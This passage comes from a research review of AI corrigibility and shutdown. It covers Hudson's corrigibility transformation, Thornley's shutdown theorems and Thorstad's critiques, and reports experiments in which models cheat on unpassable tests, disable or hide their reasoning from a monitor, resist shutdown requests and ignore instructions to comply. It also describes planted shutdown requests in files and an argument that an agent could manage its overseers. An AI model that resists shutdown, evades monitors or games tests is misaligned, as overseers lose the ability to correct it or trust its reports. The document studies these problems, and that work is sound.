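| Go straight, refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 10 | 101 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 98 | 98 |
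| Press the button first, accept requests | 98 | 99 |

The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by going back to trigger a request.

Like MONA, this method pairs a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted forecast, but the forecast comes from the agent's own predictions instead of a person's approval. The agent doesn't need to believe that people ignore it, so the leak argument against tailcalled's method doesn't apply. The agent can know that it will accept an update and still calculate what would follow if it refused.

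However, the agent does need to predict the results of refusing, which it hardly ever does. When no request comes, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so the agent can learn from those cases. But when it accepts a correction, it gets no direct evidence of what would have followed a refusal. Hudson therefore suggests forcing some refusals during training, even when the agent has chosen to accept.

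Hudson suggests that if a separate part of the network makes the forecasts, two forecasters should compete, as in *Joint Scoring Rules*, so that neither gains by steering the agent's choice.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers what Hudson calls basic goals, whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. Collecting coins is a basic goal, but continuing to want coins is not. Hudson proves that the transformed version of every basic goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's set of best actions would stay the same if someone guaranteed that it would keep its goal despite any designated update. The proof is short because the agent's reward is already calculated as if it had refused updates, so the guarantee doesn't change the calculation.

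The theorem also implies that, until the first request arrives, the transformed agent can perform as well on the original goal as an agent that still has that goal. This result assumes that the same action leads to the same outcomes whichever goal the agent has. People might violate this assumption by treating the two agents differently, although Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible agent.

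The agent also has no reason to prevent people from interrupting an action halfway through, or to tamper with its own goal or the way its actions are scored. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering would come too late to raise that reward.

This sense of "corrigible" is narrower than the four requirements of 2015. In the earlier example of the decaying wire, maintaining the wire would earn 99 + 1 and letting it decay would earn 100 + 1, so the transformed agent lets it decay. If blocking requests doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent is indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone. Hudson acknowledges this and recommends that designers make interference reduce the reward at least slightly.

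A more serious problem is that the agent may have a reason to disable backstops. The forecast assumes that the agent refuses updates, and people would presumably respond to a refusal by trying something else, such as cutting the power. If the agent can prevent that in advance, doing so may raise its forecast and therefore its reward. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the designated channels. One of Hudson's tests even counts disabling a shutdown signal from an undesignated channel as correct behaviour. People would therefore have to designate every channel they might need in an emergency.

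The method also relies on the original goal to meet two of Carey and Everitt's conditions. That goal must give the agent reasons to keep its overseers informed and to make sure it can be shut down safely.

### Agents that the agent creates

A corrigible agent is of little use if it builds an incorrigible successor. To prevent this, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates as well as to itself, so that building correctable ones doesn't lower its forecast. A penalty then discourages it from building any other kind:

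R_P = Q(s, a) − δ_P × n

Here n is 1 if the action creates an agent that isn't corrigible, or that might build one that isn't, and 0 otherwise. The penalty δ_P must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q. If Q ranges from 0 to 120, for example, a penalty of 121 outweighs any benefit from an incorrigible helper. Hudson applies the original transformation to this penalised goal and proves that the result is corrigible and never gives the agent a reason to build such helpers. He also proves that, before the first request, the agent performs as well by the penalised goal as it would without the transformation.

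The proof assumes that the designer knows exactly which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, the list of such actions could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies again here, because the agent still has a reason to look for a useful helper that the list leaves out.

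### Tests on grids

Hudson trained five versions of an agent 64 times each on a grid like the one in the example. Two tiles each sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time, one through a designated channel and the other through an undesignated one. The agent could disable either tile with a button, and it could refuse the designated signal without pressing anything. The table shows what happened at the designated tile when both tiles were active.

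| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The tile sends a signal only 90 percent of the time, so an acceptance rate of 89 percent is close to the maximum. In the fourth row, where the designer simply forbade refusal, most agents disabled the tile instead.

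In a second test, an agent earned a reward for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents with ordinary rewards refused the update about 95 percent of the time, while transformed agents accepted it 95 to 98 percent of the time. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74 percent when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit and also picked fewer ripe fruits.

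These results show that simple agents can learn the new reward and that the obvious alternatives often fail. But the grids contain no people to manipulate, and the designer knows every way an agent can block a signal.

### Asking language models to act as if they had refused

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. He gave them 64 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so they could succeed only by cheating, for instance by listing the expected answers. Another model monitored their reasoning, and Hudson told the three models that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

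One prompt told the models to pass the tests without getting caught. A second added that they could turn the monitor off. A third kept that option but told them to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without doing so.

| Average over the three models | No option to disable | Option to disable | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
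| Tried to obscure their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformation isn't meant to reduce cheating, because it leaves the original goal in place and only removes the reason to avoid being stopped. The monitor detected nearly all the cheating under every prompt. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. When given the option to disable the monitor, GLM-5-Turbo always did so, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 33 percent of tasks. Nearly all attempts to obscure reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, whose rate fell from 46.6 to 0.2 percent.

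This test shows that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal. It can't show whether training on the new reward would give a model that goal, or whether the model would keep it when given a strong reason to abandon it. The first two prompts, but not the third, also told the models not to get caught. All three mentioned that obscuring their reasoning could help. None simply told the models to leave the monitor on, so a plain instruction might have worked just as well. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust but leaves testing this to future experiments.

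### Thornley's six conditions

Hudson's theorem starts from one construction and proves what it does. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works in the other direction and asks what must be unusual about any agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. The agent in this setting can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the chance of a press, but not what it can expect after a press or without one. The theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

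1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses this prediction to evaluate its choices now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only what results.
4. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between prospects that it considers equally good.
5. If it considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it considers X at least as good as Z.
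6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a greater chance of the first and a smaller chance of the second.

Such an agent reliably tries to bring about whichever it prefers, a press or no press.

Thornley says that an agent with Armstrong's correction term breaks the first condition. Agents that set the button by intervention appear to break the sixth, which Thornley considers necessary for minimally sensible action under uncertainty, though this is inferred from the definitions. Suppose such an agent gives both button settings equal weight and values a finished task at 100 and a shutdown at 5. Leaving the button alone, preventing a press and causing one all score ½ × 100 + ½ × 5 = 52.5, if none of these actions itself reduces utility. The agent's utility function ranks the finished task higher, yet a greater chance of finishing adds nothing to its score. The bad bets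 on the button described earlier come from the same fault.

By similar reasoning, tailcalled's agent also breaks the third condition. If nobody ever wants a shutdown, the agent may finish its task equally well whether the button works or has been disabled. But the history with the disabled button scores much lower, because the agent couldn't have stopped if someone had asked. Hudson's agent seems to break the second condition, because it evaluates its actions as if it will refuse updates that it can predict it will accept.

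Thornley's second theorem explains why indifference is fragile. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or considers them exactly equal. Even a slight improvement to one of two equal prospects then makes the agent prefer it. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short or long life, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. A short life can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them.

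A third theorem shows that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, is in some cases also willing to give something up to influence a later press. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

### Comparing only lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

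In an example with an agent that wants only paperclips, resisting shutdown costs one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely:

| When the agent shuts down | Paperclips if it allows shutdown | Paperclips if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| After two steps | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both rows, so the agent allows shutdown whatever the probabilities in the table are.

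The agent need not choose at random here, even though resisting usually leads to a longer history. A competent agent never considers any length completely impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind and it would accept any bet against that length. It is therefore choosing between options that could each lead to the same set of lengths. Thornley also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get won't bribe the seller. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it runs.

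Under some further conditions, the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It doesn't have to believe this, so it can learn exactly how its behaviour affects people's decisions to shut it down and still have a reason to leave those decisions alone.

The guarantee holds only if resisting has some downside for the agent. Otherwise, the paperclip agent would have no preference in either row and might resist. Incomplete preferences can also let others lead an agent through a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

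Hudson objects that the method can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose an agent that has just received such a command has a 0.01 percent chance of still running tomorrow. It could give up one paperclip now to set up a machine that would make 1,000 tomorrow, but only if the agent is there to run it. The expected gain is only 0.1 paperclips, less than the one it gives up. But when Thornley's agent considers histories that last until tomorrow, it gives all 1,000 paperclips full weight, however unlikely those histories are. It may therefore spend its last moments setting up the machine, even though it will almost certainly be shut down before it can run it.

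### What neutrality costs

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about performance. He discusses experiments from *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), in which Cullen and colleagues build on Thornley's proposal. Their training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They measure neutrality as the uncertainty, in bits, about how long the agent will run. With two possible lengths, the highest score is one bit, reached when both are equally likely. They measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. In small grids, their agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

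Thorstad points out that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still collect much less than it could have. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. The neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, but it counts as perfectly useful because it always collects everything it can in the time it has.

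Thornley expects more capable agents to be uncertain about how long their runs will last, so they wouldn't choose at random like this. But they still wouldn't give up one coin to make a long and profitable run more likely. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. Thornley answers this kind of objection by saying that the agent has no preference between short and long runs, so it isn't failing by its own standards. However, the people who use the agent may well have such a preference, and they bear the loss.

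### Are the difficulties as general as they seem?

Thorstad also questions whether designers need to accept this drawback. He examines the claim that it would be hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't support this claim without further premises, because it leaves out what the agent can learn from a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people could similarly take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous, or prefer a history in which it obeys. Ruling this out requires assuming that the agent is badly confused about people's preferences or largely indifferent to them.

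Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a second theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). It concerns an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or reach a state it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for that state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If training makes all these reward functions equally likely, the agent has at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding shutdown.

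Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. He argues that current models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, and could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

He is right that both theorems depend on assumptions that real systems may not satisfy. But an agent that shares people's goals isn't necessarily safe either. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, such an assistant bypassed the off switch half the time. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare can give an agent a reason to manage the few people who can overrule it. If 100 overseers represent 8 billion people, and the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, harm to the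 overseers counts for only one 80-millionth of the total. Clark's argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them in charge.

### How current models respond to shutdown requests

The experiments Thorstad describes give mixed evidence. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 percent.

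In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explicitly told three leading models that complying with shutdown meant continuing to request problems. None of the models then avoided shutdown, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the resistance in the original test may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, but that doesn't explain why Grok 4 so often ignored a direct instruction to comply.

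*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), an October paper co-written by Thornley, reports a larger set of tests. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from that point. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks and from real conversations with software developers. They used 50 recordings from each of these three sources, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could stop, postpone or refuse, or first check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature.

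Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 percent in the developer conversations. The researchers also ran smaller tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check or its instructions.

| Model | Failed to comply on Terminal-Bench, with check | Same, without check | Failed to comply in developer conversations, with check | Stopped for planted requests, without check |
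|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column comes from a test in which stopping was the wrong response. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for most of these as well. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for them, but without the check it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. An agent that can't tell who sent a request is likely to either obey planted requests or ignore genuine ones. With the check, the agent learns only whether the signature is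 valid, yet non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was lower for every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instructions that accompanied the check may account for some of this improvement.

In the developer conversations, 61 percent of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. The model put the task first in about a quarter of all failures in these conversations. In 18.5 percent, it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which may be confusion more than resistance. After a warning that it had used most of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

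All these recordings were fixed before the request appeared, so the models could not influence whether anyone sent it. The tests therefore measure obedience and provide little evidence about whether a model would reassure or mislead its overseers beforehand to keep them from sending a request.
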